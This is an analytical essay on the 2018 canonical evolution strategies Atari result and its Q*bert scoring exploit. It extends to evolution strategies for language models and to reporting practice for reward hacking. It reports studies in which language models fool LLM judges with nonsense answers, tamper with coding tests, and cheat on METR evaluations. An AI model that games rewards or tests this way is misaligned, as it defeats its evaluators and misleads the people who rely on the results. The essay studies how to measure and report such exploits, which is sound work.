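The Q\*bert result alone doesn't show that evolution strategies are strong. Chrabaszcz and colleagues claimed that canonical ES performs as well as OpenAI ES and sometimes better, and this holds up without Q\*bert. They also claimed that evolution strategies behave very differently from traditional reinforcement learning, because on some games they learn to exploit the environment and score much higher. Q\*bert was the most striking evidence for this second claim, but a reinforcement-learning agent had averaged more than twice as many points on that game four months before their preprint.

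### The comparison without Q\*bert

On the other seven games, canonical ES does about as well as OpenAI ES. If we compare each canonical ES network with each OpenAI ES network on the same game at the "5 hours" mark, canonical ES has the higher average 28 times and OpenAI ES 32 times, with 3 ties. At "1 hour" the count is 28 to 35. At least two of the nine significant wins that the group reported were on Q\*bert, including the one that was probably a loss. That leaves at most seven wins on the other games, against about as many losses.

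The table shows the median score of each algorithm's three training runs at "5 hours". For comparison, it also includes scores for DQN and a human tester from *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017).

| Game | Canonical ES | OpenAI ES (our) | DQN | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 5,331 | 3,843 | 1,620 | 7,128 |
| Beam Rider | 965 | 1,306 | 8,628 | 16,927 |
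| Breakout | 80 | 19 | 386 | 31 |
| Enduro | 77 | 80 | 729 | 861 |
| Pong | 11 | 21 | 20 | 15 |
| Seaquest | 1,203 | 1,040 | 5,861 | 42,055 |
| Space Invaders | 1,685 | 1,889 | 1,692 | 1,669 |

Canonical ES leads OpenAI ES in three games and trails in four, so it is fair to call it "competitive". The abstract's phrase "the same or even better performance" is true only of particular games, such as Alien. With three training runs per game, the comparison could easily miss a moderate difference in either direction, but the group's main point was that a method from the 1970s performs comparably to OpenAI's, which does not depend on the Q\*bert result.

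Keeping up with OpenAI ES is a modest achievement, though. DQN was already an old system by 2018, and canonical ES clearly beats it only in Alien. The two are level in Space Invaders, and DQN scores higher in the other five games, by a factor of nearly nine in Beam Rider and more than nine in Enduro. These comparisons use the middle of three training runs. With the best run instead, canonical ES also leads in Pong and Space Invaders but still trails in four of the seven games.

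DQN's scores also come from less training, 200 million frames of play compared with up to a billion for even the "1 hour" networks. But canonical ES finished in ten hours on hundreds of processors, while DQN took a week or more. That speed is an advantage for anyone with enough processors, but it is unrelated to finding bugs.

### A reinforcement-learning agent with half a million points

Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained no reinforcement-learning agents, and their results table contains only evolution strategies. They based their contrast with reinforcement learning on watching how finished agents played. They described the scores from the Q\*bert bugs as unprecedented.

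As an average over test games, 263,242 was not unprecedented. These are the Q\*bert scores that Dabney and colleagues had published in October 2017, all for agents that learn by backpropagation:

| Agent | Q\*bert score |
|---|---|
| DQN | 13,117 |
| Prioritised duelling DQN | 18,760 |
| C51 | 23,784 |
| QR-DQN-0 | 26,646 |
| QR-DQN-1 | 572,510 |

The median canonical ES network, with a score of 16,673, would rank near the top of this list, between DQN and prioritised duelling DQN. The best one, with 263,242, would rank second, far behind QR-DQN-1.

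QR-DQN is a version of DQN that estimates the whole range of possible future rewards for each action, instead of only the average. It represents this range as 200 values spread evenly from the worst to the best, and still picks the action with the highest average. The two versions in the table differ only in that QR-DQN-1 squares small prediction errors when penalising them during training. This made little difference in most games, but in Q\*bert QR-DQN-1 scored more than 21 times as much as QR-DQN-0.

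Such a gap between near-identical methods looks very much like the result of an outlier run, and the test procedure made outliers more likely to appear. After every million frames of training, Dabney and colleagues froze the network, let it play for 500,000 frames and recorded its average score. The published figure is the best of these averages. Training lasted 200 million frames, which gives about 200 tests. An agent with a 1% chance of hitting on an exploit in each test would have an 87% chance of doing so at least once. The Freiburg group did not pick the best of many tests.

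Each test also contained few games if the games were long. If the 500,000 frames are the console's own, they last about 139 minutes, enough for five games of the length that the Freiburg group allowed. Three games of 950,000 points and two poor ones would give an average of roughly 572,000. Many other combinations would give the same average, and the individual scores are not public.

Dabney and colleagues did not describe how the agent earned its points. Some arithmetic helps to narrow it down, if we assume a limit of 28 minutes per game:

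- The bait loop would need 1,145 Coilys at 500 points each, or one every 1.5 seconds. This is surely too fast, because each Coily has to hatch and then chase Q\*bert up the pyramid.
- Ordinary play would need about 158 pyramids at 3,625 points each, or one every 11 seconds. That seems barely possible.
- The level-end bug, at 35,000 points a minute, would need about 16 minutes.

This makes it reasonable to suspect the level-end bug. But Dabney and colleagues did not state their time limit, and a much longer one would make the other two explanations possible again. Without a video or a description of the play, the cause is unknown.

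QR-DQN-1's score still weakens the Freiburg claim. Either QR-DQN-1 used a bug, in which case a reinforcement-learning agent exploited the same game first, or it played well, in which case reinforcement learning reached a higher average without an exploit. Either way, evolution strategies did nothing on Q\*bert that reinforcement learning could not do. We do know how the Freiburg agent played, because the group had a video of it.

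Large outliers occur in both families of methods, and not only in Q\*bert. In Seaquest, C51 scored 266,434, more than 30 times as much as QR-DQN-1 and about six times as much as the human tester.

### How one game changed a 57-game average

The Q\*bert score also affected the headline result for QR-DQN. To combine games with very different scoring systems, Dabney and colleagues converted each score to a percentage on which random play is 0% and the human tester 100%. For QR-DQN-1 in Q\*bert this gives

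$$\frac{572{,}510-163.9}{13{,}455-163.9}\approx 43.06 = 4{,}306\%$$

Averaged over 57 games, that contributed about 75.5 of the 915 percentage points in the agent's mean score. QR-DQN-0 scored 199% in Q\*bert, which contributed 3.5 points to its mean of 881%.

Leaving out Q\*bert reverses the order of the two versions:

| | Mean, 57 games | Mean without Q\*bert | Median, 57 games | Median without Q\*bert |
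|---|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN-1 | 915% | 854% | 211% | 209% |
| QR-DQN-0 | 881% | 893% | 199% | 218% |

The mean changes because of the extreme score, while the median changes because Q\*bert happened to be QR-DQN-0's middle game, with 28 games above it and 28 below. Its neighbours, Fishing Derby at 244% and Tutankham at 192%, are far apart, and removing Q\*bert moves the median to halfway between them.

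The paper's main conclusion, that QR-DQN beats C51, still holds by mean score, since C51 gets about 710% without Q\*bert. But the difference between 915% and 881% isn't good evidence that QR-DQN-1 is the better version.

### Why clipped rewards still allow exploits

Reward clipping does not reliably protect DQN and its successors from scoring bugs. It makes a 500-point Coily worth no more to the agent than a 25-point cube, but it doesn't limit how many rewards the agent can collect.

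How much an endless supply of rewards is worth depends on how quickly they arrive. DQN discounts the future, usually by a factor of $\gamma = 0.99$ per step, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. If the agent gets a clipped reward now and another every $T$ steps forever, the total value is

$$1+\gamma^{T}+\gamma^{2T}+\dots=\frac{1}{1-\gamma^{T}}$$

| Steps between rewards | Value of the endless supply |
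|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 |
| 10 | 10.5 |
| 100 | 1.6 |

A bait loop that gives a reward once every 100 steps, or nearly seven seconds, would have a discounted value of 1.6, less than changing two cubes in quick succession, so clipping and discounting together make it a poor strategy. The level-end bug, however, gave the Freiburg agent about 39 points per step on average. If those points arrived in small pieces, as ChildOfCv's theory of the bonus countdown suggests, an agent trained on clipped rewards would receive a reward on a large share of its steps, and the bug would have a far higher value than ordinary play.

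Evolution strategies use neither mechanism. Chrabaszcz and colleagues counted this among their advantages, because there is no discount factor to tune and a reward at the end of a long game counts as much as one at the start. It also means that both Q\*bert exploits would rate highly under canonical ES, which did find both. This is the best support for the idea that the two families settle on different exploits, but it is a prediction from the rules of the algorithms. Testing it would require training both kinds of agent and observing what they do.

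### Exploration or luck?

There is a good argument that the level-end bug shows something about exploration, because triggering it takes a well-timed pause after a long series of correct moves. DQN-type reinforcement-learning agents explore mainly by taking occasional random actions. Suppose the pause lasts five decisions (a third of a second) and only one of six actions leaves Q\*bert standing still. An agent acting completely at random would choose that action five times in a row once in 7,776 attempts, and would hardly ever have finished the pyramid beforehand.

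Evolution strategies explore by changing the weights, and an offspring keeps its changed weights for the whole game. A single small change might therefore produce a whole pause by making the offspring hesitate whenever the screen flashes. Chrabaszcz and colleagues made a related point in their introduction, writing that evolution strategies can explore better on some problems and that different training runs can therefore end in qualitatively different solutions. They found two exploits in Q\*bert across 18 training runs of canonical ES.

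A single success can come from a good search method or just from a large number of attempts. Almost any method that keeps varying its play will encounter some rare events in 800,000 games, and a method that copies its winners will sometimes keep one. The exploit was also fragile, and it appeared in only one of the three main training runs.

The same experiments also contain evidence of poor exploration. Most of the Seaquest networks never learned to surface for air, and most of the Enduro networks just drove in the middle of the road and bounced off the cars in front. According to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, both algorithms tended to get stuck in such local optima for long periods. If the Q\*bert result counts as evidence that evolution strategies explore well, the Seaquest failure counts as evidence against that, and it is more reliable because it occurred in most of the training runs.

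To separate search ability from luck, researchers would have to count how many training runs find the bug and compare that with another method given the same number of frames. By a standard calculation, they would need about 30 runs per method for an 80% chance of detecting even a large difference, such as a third of runs against 5%. At 4,000 processor-hours each, the canonical ES runs alone would take 120,000 processor-hours, which helps explain why nobody has rushed to do this for a video game bug.

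I think the result is decent evidence that canonical ES can find and exploit a rare event, but very weak evidence about how often it does so or whether it does so more often than reinforcement learning.

### How later accounts described the result

Press coverage began dropping the qualifications almost at once. CIO Dive reported that the researchers had beaten reinforcement-learning algorithms from a 2017 study. That study was presumably OpenAI's, in which case the researchers had only matched another evolution strategy. CIO Dive did also mention that the Q\*bert results were not consistent across test games.

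The Freiburg group itself described the work in three ways in one paper. In their review of earlier research, Fuks and colleagues wrote that the simpler canonical ES "can achieve better results" than OpenAI's method. A page later they described the results as comparable. They then called canonical ES's strategies quite poor from a human point of view to explain why they wanted to improve it. For example, a trained Pong agent might score well but still miss easy balls, and they thought this made its performance brittle and highly variable.

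None of these descriptions is false. Canonical ES did achieve better results on some games. But a reader who sees only the first phrase from the 2019 paper will believe a stronger claim than the 2018 results support. Hutter was an author of both papers.

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2018 Q*bert result, along with the papers by Salimans and by Conti, to support the claim that evolution strategies explore more extensively than reinforcement learning, tolerate delayed rewards better and are more robust to their settings. The 2018 paper is weak support for the last claim, because the best number of parents differed from game to game.

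### Evolution strategies for language models

Qiu and colleagues provided much newer evidence by using an evolution strategy to fine-tune language models, which means adjusting already trained models to do better at some task. Their largest model had eight billion parameters, several thousand times as many as the Freiburg network, yet they used only 30 offspring per iteration.

They compared it with two reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO. In GRPO, the model answers the same question several times, and backpropagation makes the better answers more likely. The main task, Countdown, is to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. The evolution strategy came first for all seven models. On average it improved accuracy by 36.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for PPO and about 21 for GRPO. They used the same evolution-strategy settings for every model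 but tuned the reinforcement-learning methods separately for each one.

They also claim that evolution strategies give more consistent results across training runs and are less prone to reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward in a way that defeats its purpose. Both claims bear directly on Q\*bert, where the agents hacked the reward.

Both claims rest on a task in which a seven-billion-parameter model learned to give short answers. Qiu and colleagues trained it four times with each setting, from different random seeds:

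| Method | Settings | Standard deviation of reward across four training runs | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategy | 2 | 0.004 and 0.008 | None seen |
| GRPO, weak or no penalty for drifting from the original model | 2 | 0.054 and 0.060 | In some cases |
| GRPO, stronger penalty | 2 | 0.038 and 0.062 | None seen |

They summarised this by saying that GRPO's standard deviation was 15.5 times higher, which compares GRPO's worst figure with the evolution strategy's best. Comparing GRPO's best figure with the evolution strategy's worst, 0.038 against 0.008, gives a factor of just under 5. The evolution strategy was steadier on this task in both comparisons, in sharp contrast to the Freiburg results on Atari.

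The evidence for the claim about reward hacking is weaker. Some GRPO models produced strings of meaningless symbols, which are short but answer nothing, and none of the eight models trained with the evolution strategy did. The 95% exact interval for the evolution strategy's true rate is still 0% to 37%. If hacking occurred in a third of training runs, as the level-end bug did in the main Freiburg table, there would be no cases in four training runs about 20% of the time and none in eight about 4% of the time. Eight clean runs are therefore encouraging but can't exclude a rarer problem. Qiu and colleagues also excluded the models that hacked the reward from their averages, so the GRPO figures don't include the most extreme behaviour.

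Their explanation for the difference was that evolution strategies optimise the reward of a whole group of similar networks, whereas reinforcement learning optimises the reward of one. A hack usually stops working when the weights change slightly, so the group as a whole gains little from it. Such and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why OpenAI ES avoided the narrow corridor in the maze.

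Q\*bert is evidence against the general claim that evolution strategies resist hacking, since one did settle on a fragile exploit there. But canonical ES follows only its best offspring, so it doesn't really optimise the average score of its population. The method used for language models is closer to OpenAI ES, which did not find the bug in its three training runs. Resistance to hacking may depend a good deal on which evolution strategy is used.

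The new method also reacts to a single winner more strongly than either Atari version. It doesn't use ranks. Qiu and colleagues subtracted the average reward from each offspring's reward and divided by the standard deviation. If 29 of 30 offspring get the same reward and one gets a much higher one, their weights in the update are

$$z_{\text{winner}}=\sqrt{29}\approx 5.39,\qquad z_{\text{others}}=-\frac{1}{\sqrt{29}}\approx -0.19$$

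However large the jackpot is, the winner gets half of the total absolute weight. It would get 8.2% in canonical ES and 0.25% in OpenAI ES. If each offspring answers many questions, one lucky answer will rarely produce such a lopsided result, and this may protect the method more than the update rule does.

### Attempts to repeat the language-model results

Later work confirmed that evolution strategies can train language models, but not that they beat reinforcement learning. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used Qiu's code for the evolution strategy and a different implementation of GRPO. They tested two models on four sets of mathematics and reasoning problems, and GRPO did better in seven of the eight comparisons.

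The two groups both tested these models on Countdown, with the following accuracies (for Qiu and colleagues, the better of two GRPO settings):

| Model | Qiu and colleagues: ES | Qiu and colleagues: GRPO | Abdi and colleagues: ES | Abdi and colleagues: GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 37.3% | 14.8% | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.8% | 14.5% | 15.2% | 37.6% |

The evolution strategy did about as well as before on the Llama model and better on the Qwen model, but GRPO's accuracy was two and a half to four times as high as before. Abdi and colleagues suggested that differences in implementation, settings or testing could explain this. For example, they reported the highest accuracy reached during training, which makes both methods look better. Still, much of the original advantage seems to have come from a weak GRPO baseline.

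Their summary also inaccurately describes the evolution strategy as within 3 to 4 percentage points of GRPO for both models. On Countdown, the Llama model trained with it was more than 22 points behind. They reported one figure per setting, with no measure of spread, and acknowledged that the method's randomness leads to high variance with only 30 offspring. So their results can't confirm that evolution strategies vary less from one training run to the next.

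Abdi and colleagues also raised a new objection. When an evolution strategy trained the Qwen model on Countdown, the model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, fell by about 10% from its best level. Countdown performance stopped improving at around 200 iterations, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling. It stayed stable with GRPO. They linked the decline to the size of the weight changes, because after 500 iterations the evolution strategy had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO had.

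Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) disputed that explanation in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*. They found that most of the movement has little effect on the model's answers, and that with suitable training the model largely keeps its other abilities. They blamed the earlier losses on overfitting to small training sets. Abdi and colleagues had used only 200 examples per task.

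*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduced EGGROLL, which builds the noise for each block of weights from much smaller matrices. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the simplest version needs 8,192 random numbers instead of nearly 17 million. The paper reported that this made training about a hundred times faster for billion-parameter models with many offspring, and that the results were competitive with GRPO on reasoning tasks. The Freiburg results are also best described as competitive.

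In recent work, Ba and colleagues gave GRPO and an evolution strategy equal computation and measured Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K answers to a question is correct. GRPO produced larger gains for a single answer, but the evolution strategy did better on average with 16 or 32 answers. In their easier setting, GRPO scored below the original, untuned model at both 16 and 32 answers in 15 of 18 comparisons.

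Their explanation starts from the variety among the offspring. Suppose one offspring always solves a problem and another never does. Asking each of them once is certain to produce a correct answer. Asking a single model twice, with a 50% chance each time, succeeds only 75% of the time. In general, if offspring $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$ and the average is $\bar p$,

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i)\;\ge\;1-(1-\bar p)^N$$

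Training ends with one model rather than a population, so this advantage carries over only if the final model keeps some of the population's variety. Ba and colleagues worked out conditions under which this happens, and their experiments suggest that it often does.

The same measure makes sense of the Q\*bert network. Its Pass@1 for the level-end bug is about 27%. With 16 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be

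$$1-\left(\tfrac{22}{30}\right)^{16}\approx 99\%$$

That network was very good for discovering what a game allows, if the failures could be thrown away, but the network that scored 16,673 almost every time was the better choice for doing well in the next game.

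## How should a result with an extreme run be reported?

Researchers who get an extreme score should publish the score of every training run, the spread of the test games, a description of how the agent earned its points, a count of how often it did so, and the results with and without those games. For canonical ES on Q\*bert, the report would look something like this:

1. The three training runs averaged 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137 points.
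2. In the best network's 30 rollouts, 8 games scored about 975,000 each and 22 scored a few thousand.
3. In the 8 high games, the agent triggered the level-end bug and collected points until the limit of 25,000 steps.
4. One of three training runs produced a network that could do this, and that network did it in 8 of 30 rollouts.
5. Without those 8 games, the network averaged between 2,100 and 6,500 points.

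Chrabaszcz and colleagues published much of this, but not the individual scores or the result without the exploit. Listing the thirty scores would have taken two lines and made any reconstruction unnecessary.

### Four ways to summarise 30 games

Two other summaries are less familiar than the mean and the median. The interquartile mean (IQM) drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. A performance profile is a curve showing, for each score τ, the fraction of games with a score above τ.

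The table applies all four to the reconstructed Q\*bert games, and then to the same network with one fewer lucky game:

| Summary | 8 exploit games in 30 | 7 exploit games in 30 | What a reader can't tell from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 263,000 | 231,000 | That no game scored anywhere near this |
| Median | 2,100 to 6,500 | 2,100 to 6,500 | That the exploit exists |
| IQM | 63,000 to 67,000 | 2,100 to 6,500 | How often the exploit occurs, or whether it does |
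| Profile at τ = 100,000 | 27% | 23% | How the agent scored the points |

The IQM behaves oddly here because the exploit rate happens to be close to one quarter. A quarter of 30 is 7.5, which rounds down to 7, so the calculation drops seven games from each end and keeps 16. Seven of the eight exploit games disappear and the eighth stays. With $L$ for a low game and $H$ for a game with the bug, that gives

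$$\text{IQM}=\frac{15L+H}{16}\approx 65{,}000$$

With one fewer success, the IQM would fall to a few thousand. If the network's true success rate is 8 in 30, a fresh set of 30 rollouts would contain seven or fewer successes about 43% of the time. The IQM also depends on rounding, and a version that gives the odd game half weight yields 35,000 to 39,000 from the same scores.

The profile is the best of the four for this network because its curve makes it obvious that there are two kinds of game. The curve drops from 100% to 27% within the first few thousand points (assuming all the low-scoring games ended in that range), stays flat until somewhere above 900,000, and then falls to zero.

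### The recommendations of Agarwal and colleagues

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) did much to popularize the IQM and the performance profile in reinforcement learning with *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They evaluated five algorithms on 26 Atari games with 100 training runs each, then repeatedly drew small samples from the results to see what a group with only a few runs might have published. The median score varied so much between samples that estimating it reliably took 50 to 100 runs, while the IQM needed far fewer.

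"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends reporting the interquartile mean (IQM) with a 95% confidence interval and a performance profile, and publishing the results of all runs. It advises against significance tests because they divide results into significant and not significant, and are easy to misread.

Their IQM is calculated differently from the one above. They first averaged each training run's test games into a single score per Atari game, then pooled these scores across $N$ training runs and $M$ Atari games. For canonical ES that means 3 × 8 = 24 scores, one of which is the exploiting network's 263,242. Averaging removes the split between that network's 8 high test games and 22 low ones before the IQM is calculated.

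Scores from different games need a common scale before they can be pooled, so the next table uses the same percentage scale as Dabney and colleagues, where random play is 0% and the human tester's score is 100%. The middle column replaces the score of 263,242 with the average of that network's low-scoring games.

| Summary of 24 scores, "5 hours" | Canonical ES | Canonical ES without the exploit games | OpenAI ES (our) |
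|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 152% | 70% to 72% | 54% |
| Median | 51% | 38% to 43% | 40% |
| IQM | 54% | 46% to 49% | 46% |
| Scores above the human tester's | 29% | 25% | 25% |
| Scores above ten times the human tester's | 4% | 0% | 0% |

More than half of canonical ES's mean comes from one network on one game. The IQM is far steadier, though it still drops by 5 to 7 points when the games with exploits are removed. The exploiting run is one of the six top scores that the IQM discards, which leaves a good Space Invaders run in the middle group that it averages. The exploiting run would have had exactly the same effect on the IQM with 14,000 points as with 263,242, so the IQM limits the influence of an extreme score without removing it entirely.

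The last two rows are points on the performance profile. Agarwal and colleagues pointed out that one outlier run can shift the profile by at most $1/(MN)$ at any threshold, which here is 1/24, or about 4 percentage points. The exploit therefore appears as a long, thin tail that reaches nearly 20 times the human score.

They also suggested the probability of improvement, which is the chance that a training run of one algorithm beats a run of the other on a randomly chosen game. Across the 72 pairwise comparisons, canonical ES has a 52% probability of improvement, counting ties as half. The exploit's size doesn't affect that figure either.

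These numbers are all imprecise with three runs per game. The recommended interval comes from a stratified bootstrap, which redraws three runs for each game separately, with repeats allowed. About 30% of the redrawn samples contain no copy of the exploiting run and nearly 4% contain three copies, so the interval for canonical ES's mean would extend from well below 100% to about 300%. Agarwal and colleagues found that such intervals tend to be too narrow with three runs.

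### Should a summary leave out the extremes?

People who compare algorithms have good reason to use robust statistics. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), a study of modified Atari games, uses the interquartile mean (IQM) because outliers can inflate the mean and overstate an agent's typical performance. The Q\*bert result is a clear example, since a comparison of 152% against 54% would badly mislead a reader choosing between canonical ES and OpenAI ES.

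*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues against using the IQM for results from a single environment. In a simple task, Cliff World, some DQN agents got stuck in a corner in every episode and never learned to find the goal. An IQM would discard those agents and make DQN look dependable, even though getting stuck is one of DQN's real shortcomings. The paper considers the IQM most useful across a collection of environments, where a few trivial or impossible games would otherwise dominate the results.

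With three training runs the IQM doesn't even remove the outlier. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) gives the formula for that case, with the scores in ascending order:

$$\text{IQM}=\frac{0.25R_1+R_2+0.25R_3}{1.5}$$

For the three Q\*bert averages, this comes to about 55,800, more than three times the middle run's score. A program that drops only whole scores would drop none of the three and return their mean, 95,017.

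A time limit on episodes can have the same effect as trimming without anyone noticing. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* shows this in Mountain Car, where a short limit clipped the worst results, made the algorithm look better on average and hid much of its variance. In Q\*bert a short limit would clip the best results, so papers should report the limit alongside the score.

Someone judging safety wants to see the extreme results that trimming removes. An agent that behaves well in 99 games and exploits a fault in the hundredth still has an excellent median. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) proposes measuring this risk with conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst few per cent of results, calculated separately across training runs and across rollouts of a fixed network. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber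 Defence* (2026) applies CVaR to agents that defend computer networks.

CVaR computed on the worst runs would miss an exploit like the one in Q\*bert. The worst three of the 30 rollouts average a few thousand points at most, which looks unremarkable, while the best three average about 975,000. When the reward itself may be faulty, a report should examine the best runs as well as the worst, because the suspicious results are at the top.

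A paper can satisfy both sides by reporting an interquartile mean (IQM) to compare algorithms and a count of the runs that found the exploit, as long as it doesn't use either figure for the other purpose.

### How many training runs are enough?

A count is only informative if the experiment had a fair chance of finding the exploit. If each training run has probability $p$ of producing it, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ runs is

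$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Chance per training run | Chance that three runs include it | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 70% | 8 |
| 10% | 27% | 29 |
| 5% | 14% | 59 |
| 1% | 3% | 299 |

The last column is approximately $3/p$. If an exploit appears in one training run out of ten, a three-run experiment would miss it nearly three-quarters of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing it, the Freiburg group would have needed 29 runs, or 116,000 processor-hours, for one game with one setting.

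This assumes that testing always reveals the exploit once a network has learned it. Thirty rollouts were ample for a network that succeeded 27% of the time. But if a network triggered the bug in only 1% of its games, 30 rollouts would have a 26% chance of showing it. At $p = 0.1$, 29 training runs would then reveal the exploit at least once only 53% of the time. With 200 rollouts per network, that 53% rises to 93%. Rollouts take far less compute than training, so running more of them is the most efficient way to improve the odds.

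Finding no exploit can also mean that the agents were too weak to reach one. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a study of a method for preventing reward hacking, raises this possibility about its own results. Training was short, most settings had a single run, and an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. For Q\*bert, it would therefore be useful to report how many networks completed the first pyramid.

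### Would sticky actions suppress the bug?

More rollouts help only if they are different games. No-op starts allow at most 31, so 200 rollouts would be mostly repeats. Sticky actions would supply new ones. When the agent chooses action $a$ at time $t$, the emulator carries out

$$A_t=\begin{cases}a & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma\\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma\end{cases}$$

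where $A_{t-1}$ is the action it carried out just before. Machado and colleagues set $\varsigma$ to 0.25 and made the draw on every frame, including the frames between an agent's decisions. A new action then starts on time in 75% of cases, one frame late in 19%, and two or more frames late in 6%.

They preferred sticky actions to replacing some actions with random ones, partly because one wrong move in Q\*bert can send the player off the pyramid. With sticky actions, an agent can let go of the joystick before Q\*bert lands, and the previous command will very probably have stopped repeating by then.

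One test of sticky actions used the Brute, an algorithm that remembers the action sequences it has tried and follows the best one. With sticky actions switched on, its score fell from 6,909 to 308 in Asterix and from 1,432 to 148 in Space Invaders. DQN's scores changed little, from 3,501 to 3,123 in Asterix and from 673 to 687 in Space Invaders. So sticky actions greatly reduce the scores of agents that replay memorised routines but have little effect on agents that react to the screen. Q\*bert was not one of the five games in this test.

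The level-end bug depends on timing, which suggests that sticky actions would stop it. With sticky actions, a memorised routine with 20 changes of action, each needing to start on an exact frame, would run correctly only 0.3% of the time. Starting conditions also determined whether the Freiburg network succeeded, so small delays throughout the game would probably lower its success rate of 8 in 30.

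But the bug itself seems to tolerate some imprecision. The AtariAge member gsampson35 triggered it by hand on a console, and a person can hardly time a whole level of moves to a sixtieth of a second. Sticky actions delay a move by a third of a frame on average, much less than a split-second pause. Once the level has failed to end, the agent only has to keep hopping and stay off the remaining disc.

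Testing the network with sticky actions would probably make the exploit rarer without eliminating it, and the exploit could still distort the average. If the network triggered the bug in just 1% of its games, those games would add nearly 10,000 points to its mean score, more than it averages in all the others. Training with sticky actions might produce a network that triggers the bug more reliably, because offspring that depended on perfect timing would usually fail. Nobody seems to have tried either experiment.

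Sticky actions are therefore better as a second test than as a cure. Playing the same saved network with and without them, and publishing the exploit rate under both conditions, would show how much the behaviour depends on exact timing. (Machado and colleagues credited their remark about Q\*bert's bugs to Ziyu Wang and did not describe the bugs, so it is unclear whether the level-end bug was among them.)

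### Recent counts of reward hacking

Researchers who study reward hacking in language models now often count training runs. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) used GRPO to train a small model to solve mathematics problems, with another language model judging its answers. Some judges of this kind accept nonsense, such as a lone opening bracket or the words "Thought process:", as a correct answer. The small model rarely produced such strings on its own, so in most runs they first added examples to the model's fine-tuning data.

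| Problems | Examples of exploits added beforehand? | Training runs | Runs in which the model learned an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Yes | 21 | 12 |
| Easy | Yes | 12 | 0 |
| Hard | No | 3 | 0 |

The total of 12 in 36 is correct but doesn't describe any of the three groups. The count also varied with the judge. On hard problems, the model exploited one judge in 3 of 3 runs, but it exploited a second judge, the model from which the first was made, in only 1 of 3. Researchers who did only one run could easily have concluded that the second judge was safe.

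Lyu and colleagues also decided in advance when to count an exploit. Every 10 steps the model answered 100 test problems twice, and they counted an exploit once its share of the 200 answers had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests. A rule like this uses the rate across answers to decide whether a training run belongs in the count, so the rate and the count of runs stay separate. For Q\*bert, an equivalent rule might count any network that triggers the bug in at least one of 30 rollouts.

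Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, trained a coding model that could pass its tests by tampering with them. Strong penalties based on a cheating detector cut the share of passing solutions that cheated from 82–91% to 1–5%. These percentages count solutions, just as the 8 in 30 for Q\*bert counts games, so they don't show how many training runs there were in which cheating became common. The group also labelled attempted shortcuts separately from successful ones. Labelling the Q\*bert games this way would show how many of the 22 low-scoring ones included a failed attempt to exploit the bug.

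Repeated runs differ in when hacking starts as well as whether it does. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs on coding problems and defined the onset as the first step at which at least half of the model's answers were hacks. They made ten runs for each of eight training set-ups, repeatedly split the ten in half, and used the median onset of one half to predict that of the other. The prediction was off by about 24% on average, and by 45% for one set-up. A count of exploits should therefore state how long training lasted, as in the Q\*bert result, where the exploit appeared in zero of three runs after "1 hour" and one of three after "5 hours".

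### Results with and without the exploit

Leaving out the exploit can mean several things, and the choice sometimes matters more than the measurement. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated in the same way. It was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a person would need) that the model completes half the time. R&D World reported three answers:

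| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours |

METR published all three together, though it did not consider any of them a robust measurement. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, discarding the attempts also removed data from some of the most informative tasks, which helps explain the very wide interval.

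The same three treatments give the Q\*bert network a score of 263,242 if the exploit games count in full, 1,500 to 4,800 if they count as zero, and 2,100 to 6,500 if they are discarded. Here the last two results are close. But discarding games has the same flaw as in METR's case. The agent can trigger the bug only after clearing the first pyramid, so the discarded games include some of its best ordinary play. A fairer figure would keep all 30 games and stop counting points when the level should have ended. That requires a record of the score over time, which any group with the saved network could produce.

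All these corrections apply to a network that has already spent part of its training on the exploit. To find out what the training method can do without the exploit, researchers would have to block it, retrain, and check what the new agent does. Lyu and colleagues blocked one loophole in the judge in four runs, and in at least three of those runs the model learned to use a different one. A Q\*bert agent that could no longer keep the first level from ending might well go back to luring Coily off the pyramid.
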